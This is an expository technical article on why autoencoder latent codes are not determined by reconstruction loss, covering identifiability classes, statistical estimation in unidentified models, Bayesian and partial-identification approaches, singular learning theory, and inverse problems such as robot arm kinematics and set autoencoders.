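# Non-identifiability of latent representations learned by reconstruction-trained autoencoders

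## What it means for a latent representation to be non-identifiable

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a compressed description of it. Its encoder f turns an observation x, such as an image or a record of which genes are active in a cell, into a code z = f(x), usually a list of numbers much shorter than x. Its decoder g turns the code back into something of the same form as x. Researchers also call z a latent representation, or a latent, because the data contain only x.

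Training adjusts f and g together to lower the reconstruction loss

L(f, g) = E‖x − g(f(x))‖²

in which E stands for the average over the data and ‖·‖² for the sum of squared differences between the entries of x and those of its rebuilt version. *A Generalized Bayesian Approach to Clustering with Dimension Reduction* (2026) gives the same objective as the typical one, written as a sum over training examples. Deep autoencoders became practical when Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov found a good way to initialise their weights. They reported in *Reducing the dimensionality of data with neural networks* (2006) that the resulting codes worked much better than those of principal component analysis (PCA), the classical technique that summarises data by its directions of greatest variance.

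The loss depends on the code only through the reconstruction g(f(x)). If two codes reconstruct an observation equally well, or two coding schemes reconstruct the data equally well, they have the same loss, and more data will not distinguish them. The representation is then non-identifiable, meaning that the data distribution and the objective together do not determine it. This can happen with a fixed decoder or with a learned one, and the two cases are easy to confuse because both leave the reconstruction perfect.

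### A fixed decoder: several codes for one observation

Sometimes the decoder is known in advance, from physics or geometry, and only the encoder is trained. Suppose the decoder is g(z) = z² and the observation is x = 4. The codes 2 and −2 both reconstruct it exactly. The same holds for every positive x, so an encoder can output the positive root throughout, the negative root throughout, or a mixture, and its loss is zero in each case. The encoder that training produces depends on inductive bias, meaning anything besides the objective and the data that favours some solutions, such as the architecture, initialisation or optimiser.

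If the code has more dimensions than the observation, infinitely many codes can produce the same observation. With g(z₁, z₂) = z₁ + z₂ and x = 4, the codes (4, 0), (1, 3) and (−10, 14) all produce x, as does every other point on the line z₁ + z₂ = 4. *InVAErt networks* (2023), a framework for running input-output models backwards, uses the word "non-identifiable" for this case, in which different inputs share an output and cannot be distinguished from that output alone.

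The code is ambiguous here because g maps different codes to the same output. A one-to-one g would remove the ambiguity. Because the decoder is fixed, each code also has a definite meaning. The codes 2 and −2 represent different states of the world, such as two settings of a joint, and at most one of them is correct in a given case.

### A learned decoder: many coding schemes for the same data

In an ordinary autoencoder the decoder learns too, and this opens a much larger freedom. Take any invertible function h on the space of codes. Replace the encoder f by h∘f, which applies f and then h, and replace the decoder g by g∘h⁻¹, which undoes h before decoding. Then for every x

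(g∘h⁻¹)((h∘f)(x)) = g(h⁻¹(h(f(x)))) = g(f(x)).

Every reconstruction stays the same, good or bad, and therefore so does the loss.

For a numerical example, let the observations be points (t, 2t) on a line in the plane. One perfect autoencoder keeps the first entry, f(x) = t, and decodes with g(z) = (z, 2z). Two others recode z by h(z) = 10z − 5 and by h(z) = z³, with decoders to match:

| Observation | Code z | Code 10z − 5 | Code z³ |
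|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 15 | 8 |
| (3, 6) | 3 | 25 | 27 |

All three have zero loss. The middle observation lies halfway between its neighbours under the first two codes, but much closer to (1, 2) under the third. Because g is one-to-one here, each observation has a single code once the decoder is fixed. *Position* (Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues, 2025) gives the everyday example of a colour, which can be described by red, green and blue or by hue, saturation and value. Both descriptions produce identical images.

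The freedom remains even when reconstruction is imperfect. Lelièvre, Pigeon and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing multimodal probability measures with autoencoders*, derive the best decoder for a given encoder when the decoder can be any function. For each code, it returns the mean of all observations that have that code, E[x | f(x) = z]. The remaining loss is the average variance within these groups. So the lowest loss an encoder can reach depends on which observations share a code, not on the numerical values of the codes. The same is true of the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is 1 minus the ratio of the loss to the loss from always predicting the mean. With the best decoder, FVE is the share of the total variance that lies between groups.

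Real networks have less freedom than this, because h∘f and g∘h⁻¹ must be functions that the network can represent. A linear decoder cannot take a cube root, so it rules out the cubed code. Extra constraints on the code narrow the choice further. In *Properties from Mechanisms*, Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021) study a model that must predict the next observation by applying a known rule m, such as the law of motion of bouncing balls, to the current code. They prove that the functions h that remain possible are exactly those that commute with m, meaning that h followed by m gives the same result as m followed by h. This allows a change of units from metres to inches but not an arbitrary warping. A standard autoencoder is the special case in which m leaves the code unchanged. Every invertible h commutes with this m, and Ahuja et al. conclude that the encoder is "essentially unconstrained".

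### Identifiable up to what?

In classical statistics, a parameter is identifiable if different values of it always give different distributions of the data. Values that give the same distribution are observationally equivalent. The encyclopedia entry *Statistical Identifiability* notes that a particular parameter may still have the same value in all the equivalent structures, in which case the data determine it. An autoencoder's solution set, the set of all parameter settings that reach the lowest expected loss, nearly always has many members, so it is similarly useful to ask which properties they all share.

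A representation is identifiable up to a class of transformations H if any two members of the solution set have encoders that differ only by some h in H. The smaller the class, the more of the code one can trust. Here are four classes, each applied to a code (3, 1):

| Class H | An example of what (3, 1) may become | What all solutions share |
|---|---|---|
| Signed permutations | (−1, 3) | Each coordinate, except for its sign and its place in the list |
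| Rotations | (1.41, 2.83), a turn of 45° | Distances and angles between codes |
| Invertible linear maps | (7, 1), from (2a + b, b) | Which quantities a weighted sum of coordinates can recover |
| All invertible maps | (27, 1), from (a³, b) | Which observations share a code |

Theorems about rotations usually also allow reflections and shifts, which together with rotations are called rigid transformations. Researchers don't expect to reduce the ambiguity below signed permutations without further conventions, because the data don't determine the order of the coordinates or which direction is positive. *DSReg* (2026) therefore defines the recovery of individual latents as recovery "up to relabeling and sign", and treats linear identifiability as a weaker property.

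A circuit illustrates the difference between the classes. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes sensors that record a resistor with temperature T, resistance R, current I and voltage V. An encoder that outputs (2T, −R, 0.5I, 3V) rescales the four quantities, so one coordinate still represents the current alone. An encoder that outputs four different weighted sums of T, R, I and V keeps all the information, but none of its coordinates represents the current alone.

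Researchers who test for recovery therefore need a score that fits the class they are testing for, and Joshi and colleagues show how easy it is to choose the wrong score. One common score, the R² of a linear regression from the codes to the true factors, cannot distinguish the rescaled encoder from the mixing one. Another, the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), pairs each code coordinate with one factor and averages the correlations. It was as high as 0.97 out of 1 for encoders that still mixed the factors, because the factors were strongly correlated with each other.

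### Consistent is not the same as correct

So far "identifiable" has meant both that all solutions agree with each other and that they agree with whatever produced the data. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) names and defines these two claims separately. Both definitions concern exact minimisers of the expected loss and include an error tolerance ε, because the encoders of real networks rarely match perfectly.

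Statistical identifiability is the claim about agreement. A model is statistically ε-nearly identifiable up to H if, for any two members of the solution set with encoders f₁ and f₂, there is an h in H such that

‖f₁ − h∘f₂‖ ≤ ε.

The norm here takes the largest gap over the data (ignoring cases of probability zero) and not the average gap.

Structural identifiability is the claim about truth. It presupposes a hidden quantity u(x) behind each observation. The model ε-nearly identifies u up to H if, for every encoder f in the solution set, there is an h in H such that

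‖h∘f − u‖ ≤ ε.

Setting ε to zero gives the exact versions, and the versions with positive ε are usually called "near-identifiability". *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) gives a result of the statistical kind for models of p observed binary variables. Under its regularity conditions, the decoder parameters of any two equivalent solutions agree after a rotation, up to an error of at most C·exp(−c(log p)²). This bound shrinks faster than any inverse power of p, so when p is large, the parameters are almost fully determined up to rotation.

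If two encoders each lie within ε of the true latent u after a rotation, then they lie within 2ε of each other after a rotation. But estimates can agree without being correct, as ordinary regression shows. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let y = x², and fit a straight line by least squares. With unlimited data everyone obtains the same line, y = x − 1/6, even though the true relationship is a parabola. Nelson and colleagues also use misspecified regression as an example. The coefficients are statistically identifiable, but the true function is not structurally identifiable, and the data instead identify the linear function nearest to it.

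PCA behaves the same way. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) show three datasets with identical principal components: a single Gaussian cloud, a mixture of several Gaussians, and a line drawing of a dinosaur. Rerunning PCA on the dinosaur gives the same two axes, but the curve that generated the points can't be determined from them.

In econometrics, Koopmans and Reiersol (1950), in *The Identification of Structural Characteristics*, asked whether only one structure in a model could have generated the observed distribution. This question assumes that the model contains the true structure. Hendry, Lu and Mizon (2001), in *Model Identification and Non-unique Structure*, split identification into uniqueness, correspondence to reality and interpretability, and warned that a correctly identified model need not correspond to the underlying structure.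 There may not even be a single true u. In the circuit, Ohm's law fixes V once I and R are known, and R depends on T, so the pair (T, I) describes the state as completely as all four quantities do, and which list counts as the true one depends on the purpose.

Agreement between a few training runs is even weaker evidence of identifiability. The statistical definition covers the entire solution set, but runs that differ only in their seed (the number that fixes the random choices of training) share an architecture and an optimiser, so they may all reach solutions in the same small part of that set. Disagreement does not prove non-identifiability either. Reizinger and colleagues point out that most identifiability theory assumes infinite data and fully converged training, so two real runs may differ only because neither reached the minimum.

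### When the ambiguity matters

*Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (Xi and Bloem-Reddy, 2022) offers a practical test. A task computed from the codes is identifiable if its result is the same for every equivalent solution, even if the representation itself is not identifiable. When the only ambiguity is a rotation about the origin, the length of a code vector passes this test, but the value of its third coordinate does not. Some causal discovery methods rely on checking whether two coordinates are statistically independent. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs doesn't change the result of that check, but rotation can.

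Interpreting single coordinates is among the most demanding uses of a latent representation, since it requires identifiability up to signed permutations or something close to it. Comparing runs can fail even when nobody interprets the coordinates. In *Identifying metric structures of deep latent variable models*, Syrota, Zainchkovskyy and colleagues (2025) retrained a model from scratch on the same gene-activity data. The clusters of cell types were similar each time, but the distances between clusters changed significantly. A biologist who took two neighbouring clusters for related cell types could therefore have drawn a different conclusion from the next run.

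To fix this, they replace the straight-line distance between two codes with the length of the shortest path between them, measured after decoding the path into the space of observations. Recoding by h moves the path and adjusts the decoder to match, so the decoded path does not change. In the example of the line, the distance from (1, 2) to (2, 4) is √5 under all three coding schemes. The proof requires smooth, one-to-one decoders that trace out the same surface, a condition that some autoencoders violate.

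Non-identifiability matters more when the latent is a scientific parameter, because its value is the result. With a fixed decoder, the wrong root is a wrong measurement, however good the reconstruction. With a learned decoder, the harm can be less direct. Chemists who simulate molecules use an encoder's output as a "collective variable", a coordinate along which they push the simulation out of states where it would otherwise stay stuck. The force they apply depends on the variable's gradient, and Lelièvre and colleagues warn that variables with sharp transitions make the simulation unstable. A steep h can therefore destabilize the simulation without changing the reconstruction loss.

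Non-identifiability need not matter for plain compression. Someone who stores images as codes to save space can recover them with any encoder and decoder in the solution set, as long as both come from the same training run. In the line example, the cubing encoder turns (3, 6) into 27, which the original decoder would turn into (27, 54) instead of back into (3, 6).

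## What statistics says about estimating a quantity the data do not determine

A training run computes an encoder from data, so the general theory of statistical estimation applies to it. Much of that theory can be worked out by hand in a model with two parameters, a and b, where each observation is normally distributed with mean ab and variance 1. If the true mean is 6, then (1, 6), (2, 3), (3, 2), (−2, −3) and every other point on the curve ab = 6 give the same distribution of data. The likelihood depends only on the product ab, so it reaches its maximum at every point on the curve where ab equals the sample mean. The smallest possible autoencoder has the same structure, because its encoder multiplies x by a and its decoder multiplies the code by b, which reconstructs x as abx.

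### Why no estimator works at two equivalent points

An estimator is any rule that turns a dataset into a guess of a parameter's value. It is consistent at a particular value if, whenever that value generates the data, its guesses converge to that value as the sample grows.

No estimator can be consistent at both (2, 3) and (3, 2). The two points generate datasets with the same probabilities, so the estimate has the same distribution whichever point is the true one. Because the points are about 1.41 apart, no estimate can lie within 0.7 of both, and the chances of landing within 0.7 of each add up to at most 1. Consistency at both points would require each chance to approach 1 as the sample grows. At every sample size, the estimator misses at least one of the two points by 0.7 or more at least half the time.

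The argument doesn't depend on the normal distribution or on any particular estimation method, so it applies to a neural network as well as a sample average. An estimator can still be consistent at one of the points. For example, an estimator that always returns (2, 3), regardless of the data, is consistent at (2, 3) but nowhere else.

Dufour and Hsiao (2007), in *Identification*, give a similar example in which the mean of X is µ₁ − µ₂. The data determine this difference but not µ₁ or µ₂ individually, unless one adds information such as µ₂ = 3µ₁. In the product model, the identifiable quantities are the functions of ab, including the prediction for the next y and whether a and b have the same sign. The sample mean ȳ estimates ab with a standard error of 1/√n, where n is the number of observations.

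### What maximum likelihood converges to

Apart from terms that don't involve a or b, the log-likelihood of the product model is −(n/2)(ab − ȳ)², so every point with ab = ȳ maximises it. Abraham Wald proved in 1949 that maximum likelihood estimates converge to the true parameter under regularity conditions, but his theorem requires identifiability.

Redner (1981), in *Note on the Consistency of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate for Nonidentifiable Distributions*, extended Wald's consistency results to non-identifiable models. The proof merges all parameter values that give the same distribution into a single point and shows that the estimate converges to that point. *Consistency of the MLE under mixture models* (2016) illustrates this with an exponential distribution that has a rate θ₁ and a second parameter θ₂ with no effect. If the distance between two parameter pairs is defined as the difference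 in their rates, the estimate converges regardless of θ₂.

In the product model, the estimates approach the curve ab = 6 but need not converge to a point on it. For example, a rule could give (2, ȳ/2) when n is even and (3, ȳ/3) when n is odd. Both estimates maximise the likelihood exactly. As n grows, the estimate keeps alternating between values near (2, 3) and values near (3, 2), while the product of its two components converges to 6.

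In *On the Consistency of Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis*, Datta and Chakrabarty (2023) analyze this problem for probabilistic PCA, a model closer to an autoencoder. The model assumes x = Wz + ε, with a normally distributed latent z and normal noise ε of variance σ². The data have covariance WWᵀ + σ²I, which doesn't change if WR replaces W for any rotation R. Datta and Chakrabarty prove that the maximum likelihood estimates of W and σ² converge in probability when all rotated versions of W are treated as equivalent. The formula for the estimate of W contains an arbitrary R, which people often set to the identity by convention.

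An estimate can also approach the solution set without recovering all of it. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, separates the requirement that every estimated point be close to some true solution from the requirement that every true solution be close to some estimated point. Her example is a set of inequalities whose true solutions form a segment, with θ₁ anywhere from 0 to 6 and θ₂ = 2. An upper and a lower limit on θ₂ coincide along this segment, but sampling noise tilts them so that they cross. The best-fitting region may then lie near only part of the segment, and that part differs from sample to sample. The remedy is to keep every value that fits almost as well as the best one, with a tolerance that shrinks slowly as the sample size n grows. A single trained network can meet only the first requirement, and training a handful of networks from different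 seeds comes little closer to meeting the second.

### A local test

Nobody can search for equivalent points by comparing all pairs of parameter values in a large model. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, gave a test that needs only derivatives at one point. It uses the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the distribution of the data reacts to small changes in the parameters. Its entries are the average products of the derivatives of the log-density. In the product model these derivatives are b(y − ab) and a(y − ab). Since (y − ab)² averages 1, the matrix has rows (b², ab) and (ab, a²), and its determinant is

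b²a² − (ab)² = 0.

At (2, 3), the rows of the matrix are (9, 6) and (6, 4). Multiplying the matrix by the direction (2, −3) gives zero, so a small step in that direction has no first-order effect on the distribution of the data. This direction is tangent to the curve ab = 6 at (2, 3). In the perpendicular direction, (3, 2), the information per observation is 13. The matrix has rank 1, so the data constrain the parameters in only one of the two directions.

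Rothenberg proved that, under weak regularity conditions, a parameter value is locally identifiable exactly when the Fisher information matrix is nonsingular there. Locally identifiable means that no other value in some neighbourhood gives the same data distribution. The study notes *Rothenberg (1971)* include the easily overlooked condition that the matrix's rank must be constant near the point. For example, if y ~ N(θ³, 1), the information is 9θ⁴, so the rank drops to zero at θ = 0, yet the mean still determines θ. Dufour and Hsiao warn that in finite samples, estimators in such borderline cases behave much like those of unidentified models.

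Because the test is local, it also misses equivalent values that lie far apart. If y ~ N(θ², 1), the information at θ = 2 is 16, so the model passes the test there, although θ = −2 gives the same distribution of y. The test would also miss the ambiguity in an encoder trained through the known decoder g(z) = z², since z and −z give the same output.

### What a prior can and cannot add

A Bayesian analysis with a proper prior always returns a proper posterior distribution, whether or not the model is identified. San Martin and Gonzalez (2010) credit Dennis Lindley with the well-known remark that unidentifiability causes "no real difficulty" in the Bayesian approach. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agrees that the analysis is possible but says that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is identical to the prior.

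Give a and b independent standard normal priors. The posterior is then proportional to

exp(−(a² + b²)/2) · exp(−n(ab − ȳ)²/2).

As n grows, the second factor concentrates the posterior on the curve ab = 6. Along the curve, the density of a becomes proportional to exp(−(a² + 36/a²)/2)/|a|, which doesn't depend on n. The posterior median of |a| is √6, about 2.45. If the prior standard deviation of b is 3 instead of 1, the median becomes √2, about 1.41, although the data and the fit are the same. Under either prior, the probability that a is positive is one half both before and after the data, so it is a quantity of Poirier's kind.

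Data do change beliefs about a. Under the standard normal prior, the median of |a| was only 0.67. But the data change these beliefs only by providing information about ab, and the prior determines what each value of ab implies about a. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, states the general rule for parameters split into φ, which fixes the distribution of the data, and λ, which has no further effect on it. The distribution of λ given φ is the same before and after any dataset. Jiang (2016), in *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification*, describes the large-sample limit as a normal distribution for the identified part times the conditional prior for the rest.

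Gustafson's example is an HIV survey of 787 people, with 699 negative tests, 52 positive tests and 36 missing results. How common HIV is depends partly on the share of positives among the missing results. If the prior for that share is uniform, its posterior is uniform too, however many people take part. One can instead assume that results are missing at random, meaning that whether a result is missing is unrelated to infection. Gustafson gave this assumption and the unrestricted model equal prior weight, and the assumption's posterior weight rose to 0.789, even though no data can test it. His formula for the change contains the sample size and the number of missing results, but not the number of positive tests. The two priors predict different amounts of missing data, and the survey had few missing results. A Bayesian preference between hypotheses can thus come from side effects of the priors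 rather than from evidence about the question that the data leave open.

### Reporting the whole set

Another option is to leave out the prior on the missing results. If all 36 were negative, the infected share of the sample would be 52/787, or 6.6%. If all were positive, it would be 88/787, or 11.2%. Apart from sampling error, the infected share of the population lies between these limits. The width of the interval equals the share of results that are missing.

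Economists call this approach partial identification. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, describes it as first finding the identification region, the set of values consistent with the data and the most credible assumptions, and then showing how each further assumption shrinks it. Assuming that results are missing at random, for example, reduces the interval to a single estimate, 52/751 or 6.9%. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", conclusions become less credible as their assumptions become stronger, so a reader should be able to see which assumption a conclusion depends on.

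In the product model, the region for the pair (a, b) is the curve ab = 6. The region for a alone is every number except zero, which is nearly useless. The data do bound some other quantities without determining them. For instance, a² + b² must be at least 12. If outside knowledge puts a between 1 and 3, then b lies between 2 and 6. Assuming that a and b are equal and positive leaves one point, about (2.45, 2.45), but anyone who doubts that assumption has no reason to accept the point.

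Critics of this approach mainly complain that the regions are often too wide to be useful. William Cochran, who helped propose an early version for surveys, later made the same complaint. Manski answers that a wide region accurately describes what the data support. He also rejects the usual alternative of choosing the simplest hypothesis that fits, because he knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. A penalty that favours simple codes may therefore make an autoencoder's training runs agree without making the codes correct. A simple code can still be a good choice if it takes little storage or is easy to use.

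*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) combines the set-based and Bayesian approaches. It derives a posterior over identified sets instead of points and proves that, under its conditions, this posterior concentrates around the true set. In the product model, this approach would give a posterior for ab, and therefore a posterior over curves, without requiring a prior on the position along the curve.

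### When the solution set crosses itself

The usual large-sample approximation to a posterior is a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the Fisher matrix, divided by n. It is undefined when the Fisher matrix is singular. Along the smooth curve ab = 6, we can use the product ab as one of the coordinates, and the approximation holds for that coordinate. If the true mean is 0, the solutions are both axes of the plane, which cross at the origin. The Fisher matrix is entirely zero there, and no smooth change of coordinates removes the crossing.

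The Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models of this kind, which include most neural networks. Its central quantity is a volume, namely the prior probability of the parameters whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, this volume is roughly proportional to

ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, and m is its multiplicity. A smaller λ means that more parameters are nearly optimal.

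| Model with two parameters | Solutions | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parameters identifiable | One point | 1 | 1 |
| True mean ab = 6 | A smooth curve | 1/2 | 1 |
| True mean ab = 0 | Two crossing lines | 1/2 | 2 |

Watanabe showed that the negative log of the probability a Bayesian model gives to the data is approximately

nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

where L is the average loss of the best parameters on the sample. Between two regions of parameter space that fit equally well, a Bayesian learner thus comes to favour the one with the smaller λ. A region with a slightly worse fit can also win while n is small. It loses later, because the cost of a worse fit grows in proportion to n and the other terms only logarithmically.

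Volume also affects how the posterior is distributed along the two crossing lines. With a flat prior on the square where a and b both run from −1 to 1, and a sample mean of exactly 0, the region where both parameters are within 0.1 of zero contains 1% of the prior. It contains about 14% of the posterior when n is ten thousand, 39% when n is a million and 68% when n is a trillion. Nearly optimal parameters are most plentiful around the crossing, so with enough data the posterior concentrates there under any smooth prior that is positive at the crossing. Along the curve ab = 6, by contrast, each segment's share of the posterior settles at a value that depends on the prior as n grows.

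These results describe samples from a posterior, but gradient descent does not produce such samples. The product model shows a difference. One step of size η on a single observation, with error r = y − ab, multiplies a² − b² by 1 − η²r². With very small steps this factor is practically 1, so when the true mean is 0, a run that starts at (2, 1) ends near (1.73, 0), far from the crossing that a Bayesian learner would favour. Larger steps on noisy data shrink a² − b² and move the run towards the crossing, but slowly. If η is 0.01, it takes about ten thousand steps to cut a² − b² to roughly a third. Where the run ends depends on its starting point, step size and length, none of which appears in Watanabe's formula.

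Experiments on real networks are more favourable to singular learning theory. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the architecture behind language models, to solve regression problems from examples in their input. With a moderate variety of training problems, the networks first behaved like a general regression method and later specialised in the problems they were trained on. The researchers estimated a local version of λ around the weights during training. They explain the switch as a changing trade-off between loss and complexity, which favours the simpler general solution first and the better-fitting specialised one later. The Bayesian formula suggests the same order, but only by analogy, because it concerns growing datasets rather than longer training. The theory offers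 good hypotheses about which solution a network will reach, but it doesn't yet predict the outcome of a given run.

### A trained encoder as an estimator

A training procedure is an estimator that takes a dataset and a seed and returns an encoder. Manski analyses estimators by following the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who proposed in 1949 to imagine that the distribution of the observations is fully known. Any uncertainty that would still remain is an identification problem, and the rest is sampling error. The definitions by Nelson and colleagues, which use the expected loss, apply the same separation to encoders.

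Suppose that one training run of the product model always ends with a = 2 and another, with a different seed, always ends with a = 3:

| Observations | Sample mean | First run | Second run | Error in ab | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.1 | (2, 3.05) | (3, 2.03) | 0.1 | 1.43 |
| 10,000 | 6.01 | (2, 3.005) | (3, 2.003) | 0.01 | 1.42 |
| No limit | 6 | (2, 3) | (3, 2) | 0 | 1.41 |

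More data removes the error in ab and leaves the disagreement about a and b almost untouched.

Ordinary error bars can hide non-identifiability. A researcher who resamples the data a thousand times and retrains with the first seed each time will always get a = 2, and may report it with great confidence. Retraining with other seeds can expose the problem. Dufour and Hsiao warn that estimates and confidence sets for unidentified parameters have no clear interpretation, and that they mislead most when the statistical tools give no sign that the parameters are unidentified.

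Restrictions on the model can reduce the ambiguity. Nelson and colleagues assume that all best solutions give the same reconstructions and that the decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L. They prove that the encoders then agree, after a rigid transformation, to within

ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model. The square root is 0.46 when L is 0.1 and still 0.14 when L is 0.01, so the guarantee tightens slowly as the decoder comes closer to preserving distances. The sample size doesn't appear in it. In their tests on synthetic data, regularisation and other training settings changed the agreement between autoencoders in the way the theorem predicts.

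New kinds of measurement can help too. In the model of binary variables from *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions*, exact identifiability fails for any finite number of variables, but consistent estimation becomes possible when the number of variables and the number of people grow together. In the product model, a second instrument whose readings have mean a + b would narrow the possible pairs (a, b) more than any number of further readings of y. If that mean is 5, only (2, 3) and (3, 2) remain.

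## Encoders trained through a known decoder: robot arms and medical scans

Robotics and medical imaging have decoders that are known in advance. Trigonometry gives the position of a robot's hand for any setting of its joints, and a formula predicts the signal that an MRI scanner records from tissue with given properties. Engineers and doctors usually need to solve the reverse problem, such as finding the joint angles that bring the hand to a cup. They can train an encoder to solve it while keeping the decoder fixed.

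A known decoder g makes it easy to generate labelled pairs (x, z) by choosing a code z and computing x = g(z). Training can then penalise the difference between the encoder's output and z, or ignore z and penalise the difference between x and its reconstruction. These two losses have very different effects when an observation has several correct codes.

### Averaging two correct answers

Return to the decoder g(z) = z² and suppose that z = 2 and z = −2 are equally likely. Every observation is then 4, and the encoder has to give a single output ẑ for it. The average squared error on the labels is

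½(ẑ − 2)² + ½(ẑ + 2)² = ẑ² + 4,

which is lowest at ẑ = 0. The decoder turns this code into 0 instead of 4. Training through the decoder minimises (4 − ẑ²)² instead. This loss is zero at 2 and at −2, but 16 at the average.

A larger network or dataset does not help the label-trained encoder, because the mean of the codes that share an observation always minimises squared error. Averaging is harmless only if the mean also decodes to that observation. With g(z₁, z₂) = z₁ + z₂, for example, the average of (4, 0) and (1, 3) is (2.5, 1.5), which still sums to 4.

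Labels carry information that the reconstruction loss does not use. If z is 2 in 90% of cases and −2 in the rest, the label-trained encoder outputs the mean, 1.6, which decodes to 2.56 instead of 4. An encoder trained through the decoder can still end at −2, which reconstructs the input perfectly but is the wrong code in 90% of cases.

A robot arm with two links of length 1 has the same problem. If θ₁ is the angle at the shoulder and θ₂ the bend at the elbow, the hand is at

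(cos θ₁ + cos(θ₁ + θ₂), sin θ₁ + sin(θ₁ + θ₂)).

The arm can reach the point (√2, 0) with its elbow up, at angles (45°, −90°), or with its elbow down, at (−45°, 90°). The average of these settings, (0°, 0°), straightens the arm and puts the hand at (2, 0), about 0.59 too far out.

Bishop (1994) demonstrated this failure in *Mixture Density Networks*. He generated pairs from x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt) plus a little noise, so that in the middle of the range three values of t lead to about the same x. A network trained by least squares to recover t from x produced a smooth curve through the average of those values, far from most of the data.

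Michael Jordan and David Rumelhart proposed a remedy in 1992 called distal supervised learning. One network, the decoder, first learns to predict the result of each motor command. A second network, the encoder, then outputs commands and is trained to reduce the gap between the result and the goal. The loss doesn't compare its commands with correct ones, so the encoder isn't pushed to average different commands that achieve the same goal.

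### What selects the branch

Training through the decoder has to end at one of the correct codes, and the mechanics of gradient descent determine which. Treat the code ẑ itself as the adjustable quantity. Each step with step size η changes it by

2η · (x − g(ẑ)) · g′(ẑ),

where x − g(ẑ) is the reconstruction error and g′(ẑ) is the slope of the decoder at the current code. For x = 4 and g(z) = z², the change is 4ηẑ(4 − ẑ²).

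With η = 0.01, a code that starts at 0.5 first moves up by 0.075 and ends at 2, while one that starts at −0.5 first moves down by 0.075 and ends at −2. The reconstruction error is 3.75 at both starting points, but the slope of the decoder is 1 at the first and −1 at the second. The starting weights therefore determine the branch, because they set the sign of the first output. The step size can also affect the branch. A code that starts at 3 ends at 2 if η is 0.01, but if η is 0.06, the first step moves it past zero to −0.6 and it ends at −2.

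At exactly 0 the slope is zero, so training never changes the code, even though the reconstruction is about as bad as it can be. The gradient also vanishes for a straight arm with the target (√2, 0), because the hand needs to move inwards but a small turn of either joint moves it sideways. Starting with a slight bend at the elbow avoids this, and training then increases the bend on the same side.

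Once the code reaches 2 or −2, the error is zero and further training changes nothing, so an encoder on the wrong branch stays there.

A network computes all its codes with the same weights, so the branches of different observations are linked. Suppose the training data contain only the observations 1 and 4. Two straight-line encoders reconstruct both perfectly:

| Observation | Code (x + 2)/3 | Reconstruction | Code x − 2 | Reconstruction |
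|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.78 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The encoder x − 2 puts its two training observations on different branches and must cross zero between them, so it fails on 2 and 3. Adding those observations to the training data would expose the failure. A more flexible network could still fit all four with the codes −1, 1.41, 1.73 and 2, but only by crossing zero steeply between 1 and 2. Before training, a network's output usually changes slowly with x, so neighbouring observations tend to start on the same side of zero and end up on the same branch. This is useful for a robot arm, since a small movement of the hand should not require the elbow to flip.

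### When every encoder has to jump

An encoder for z² can always return the positive root and so stay continuous, but for some decoders no correct encoder is continuous. Let z be the direction of a rod whose two ends look alike, and let the observation be x = (cos 2z, sin 2z), which repeats every half turn. Suppose a correct encoder outputs 0° at the rod's starting position. If the code changed continuously as the rod turned, it would reach 180° after half a turn. But x would then be back at its starting value, for which the encoder outputs 0°. The encoder gives only one output for each x, so the code must jump during the half turn.

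Writing the direction as a point on a circle, (cos z, sin z), removes the jump between 359° and 0° but not the jump between 0° and 180°, because those two angles are opposite points on the circle.

Most neural networks are continuous functions, so they can only approximate a jump with a steep stretch, where the code runs from 180° back to 0°. On that stretch, the reconstruction passes through wrong values, including the point opposite x. If the training data are a hundred evenly spaced observations, the whole stretch can fit between two of them, where it does not affect the training loss.

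Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *FSPool*, describe the same obstruction in autoencoders for unordered sets of points. Their decoder is learned, but it outputs a list, and the loss ignores the list's order. The step from list to set is therefore a fixed many-to-one map, in which n! different lists of n points give the same set. Each output is responsible for one point, and they use the term "responsibility problem" for the difficulty of assigning points to outputs.

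Their proof uses two opposite points on a circle, which behave like the ends of the rod. After half a turn the set is the same, so the decoder must output the same list. But if each output had followed its point continuously, the two entries would have swapped, so at some angle both outputs must jump across the circle. *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets* (2023) extends the result to an uncountably infinite class of discontinuities.

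To test how much this matters in practice, Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on regular polygons that differed only in their rotation. An ordinary decoder showed the predicted jump with 4 points. It learned slowly and reconstructed poorly with up to 8 points, and with 16 or more it produced the same set for every input. Larger codes and layers didn't help. Zhang and colleagues' own design reconstructed sets of up to 128 points almost perfectly. Its encoder sorts the features of the points and stores the order, which the decoder then reverses. A quarter-turn of a square now permutes the outputs, so no jump is necessary. However, the stored order bypasses the code. *Deep Set Prediction Networks* (2019) points out that such a decoder cannot work without the encoder, so it cannot predict a set from something else, such as a photograph.

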